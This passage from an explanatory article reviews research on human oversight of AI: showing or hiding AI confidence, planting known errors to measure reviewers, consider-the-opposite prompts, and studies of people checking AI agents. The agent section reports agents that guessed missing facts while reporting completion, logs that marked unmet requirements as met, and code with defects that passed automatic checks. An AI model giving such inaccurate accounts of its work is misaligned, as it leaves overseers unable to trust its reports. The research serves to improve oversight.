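The benefit didn't last as people gained practice. In a later round, people from the same pool had become much more accurate without AI, and search results with quotes no longer helped them. The full output, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate.

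The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide when its confidence was above 62% and gave the other sentences to people who saw the quotes. When those people's majority answer was used, the arrangement was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the AI's accuracy figures imply that it made about 236 errors, and that more than half of them (about 125) were in sentences it decided alone, so no reviewer saw them.

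### Showing or hiding the AI's confidence

Two of the economists who ran the chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists have also studied how much of an AI's assessment people should see. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for correct answers. The AI model GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true.

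When the AI was certain that a statement was true, participants spent about 40% less time on it than when the AI gave a probability of 50%. This is fairly direct evidence that people check confident verdicts less. Part of the difference may be because the AI was confident about easier statements, although those were only slightly easier for people. Participants saw the probability from the start, so we don't know whether it matched what they already believed. They did know that about two-thirds of the statements were true, which would have made "true" the more expected answer in general.

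The researchers then compared five arrangements.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | No AI assessment | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | No AI assessment of the individual statement | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% |

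When people made all the decisions, hiding the AI's assessment led them to spend about 4 seconds more per statement, on top of an average of 45, but made them about 3.5 percentage points less accurate. The extra checking did not make up for losing the AI's information, so more scrutiny does not always improve accuracy.

Participants checked the AI's confident assessments less, but they also relied on them too little. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this under-reliance mainly to participants' overconfidence in what they had found themselves.

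The researchers also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best arrangement would still give some statements to people, but it would be negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. An organisation that wants people to review a model this good would need a reason other than average accuracy, such as finding out when the model starts to fail.

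### Planting errors

Airport security officers have a similar problem, because bombs and guns are extremely rare in the bags they check, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries therefore require *threat image projection*. The system inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the system planted it.

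Planted threats also show how well each officer checks. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw over four years at a European airport. The system planted threats in 2.9% of bags. Officers who found more planted threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

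A fair score for one officer takes many planted images, because some are much harder than others. With about 100 images, the scores reached a *reliability* of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

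*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

By this formula, an officer would need about 170 planted images to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. If planted images appeared in 2.9% of bags, the officer would have to screen more than 13,000 bags to see 390 of them.

*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested whether planted threats are too easy to recognise as fakes. Security officers found a threat more easily when it lay at an unnatural angle to the other items in the bag. About one planted image in six had this flaw, but the effect was small. Without it, officers at the airport that supplied the images would have missed an estimated 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. The analysis shows that planted threats measure detection well. It does not show that they make officers better at finding real threats,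 and cites earlier work for that benefit.

None of these airport studies planted errors among AI verdicts, but a hospital could adapt the method. It could add an old scan with a known cancer to a radiologist's list, show "normal" as the AI's verdict, and tell her the truth as soon as she signed the report. To test how she checks verdicts that confirm what she expected, the hospital would have to choose a cancer she was likely to overlook at first. If she noticed it right away, the verdict would contradict her. Cancers that both a radiologist and the AI once missed would be good candidates.

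Planted errors would also improve the hospital's estimates from random checks, which assume that radiologists catch every error. If radiologists caught 60% of planted errors and found 6 real errors in a random sample, the sample probably contained about 10 real errors.

However, planting errors makes the AI look less accurate than it is. In the earlier screening example, about one all-clear in 1,500 missed a cancer. If the hospital planted errors in 3% of all-clears, wrong all-clears would become about 45 times as common. Radiologists might respond by recalling more healthy patients, so the hospital would need to track false alarms too.

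### Asking why the answer might be wrong

With a *consider-the-opposite* prompt, people have to think of reasons their answer could be wrong before they settle on it. A radiologist who agreed with an AI that a scan was normal might have to name the place where a tumour would be easiest to miss, and look there again. This could help with false confirmations, because she has to consider an alternative that neither she nor the AI has raised.

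Jain and colleagues tested a similar design, in which one group saw two complete cases from the AI, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This avoided the over-reliance that a single case with a judgment had caused, but it didn't make people more accurate than they were without AI, even when the AI's original judgment was right. The group also did significantly worse than people who saw only search results and quotes. They may have ignored both arguments or found them equally persuasive.

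In that experiment, the AI did the arguing and nobody had to question their own answer, so it didn't quite test a consider-the-opposite prompt. The chatbot also supplied the challenge in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle. Neither experiment shows whether reviewers would find more shared errors if they had to challenge their own answers.

The timing of the prompt also matters. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists might have to write down their reasons, or get a second radiologist's opinion, when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. This could prevent careless overrides, but it would make agreeing easier than disagreeing. To keep radiologists checking verdicts they expected, a hospital should also prompt them when they agree with the AI. It could choose these cases at random so that the prompt doesn't hint that something is wrong.

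### People overseeing AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites or writing and testing a program, and then reports that it has finished. Its user may have to review a long log of actions as well as the result.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, an agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

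Several participants said they looked into the details only when something in the result seemed unlikely or wrong. In the second study, one said they would double-check if an agent's path differed from their own approach. Others said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. These comments suggest that people check unexpected results more, but the researchers didn't ask participants beforehand what output they expected, so the studies can't show how much expectations affected checking.

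The third study compared the ordinary log with a new interface that listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met, and pointed out its assumptions. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the gain came entirely from accepting more correct answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The check marks may have contributed, because they followed the agent's own account even when the log wrongly listed a requirement as met.

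In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about when they check its work. The users checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time, not very interested in the task, or confident in the AI. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. But a user who relies on the AI's past successes knows only about the failures she noticed.

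The researchers then had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The passing checks amounted to an all-clear, although the instructions included a warning that they covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

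In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of these they did only something general, such as rerunning an example. In one task, the program ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's balance. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the mistake, but testing a cancelled charge would not. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks and recognised it in 30. Counting how often people check would therefore greatly overstate how often they could have found the error.

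Feedback may have helped participants fix more silent defects. After the first three tasks, they learned how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, but not more frequent. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Two of the six tasks had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, which let Dissanayake and colleagues see whether an obvious failure made people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the drop may be exaggerated. The researchers also didn't record whether participants expected the agent's code to be correct, so they can't show that the correct task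 restored that expectation. If vigilance does fade this quickly, planting an error in 3% of cases might measure how well reviewers check but not keep them alert between planted errors.
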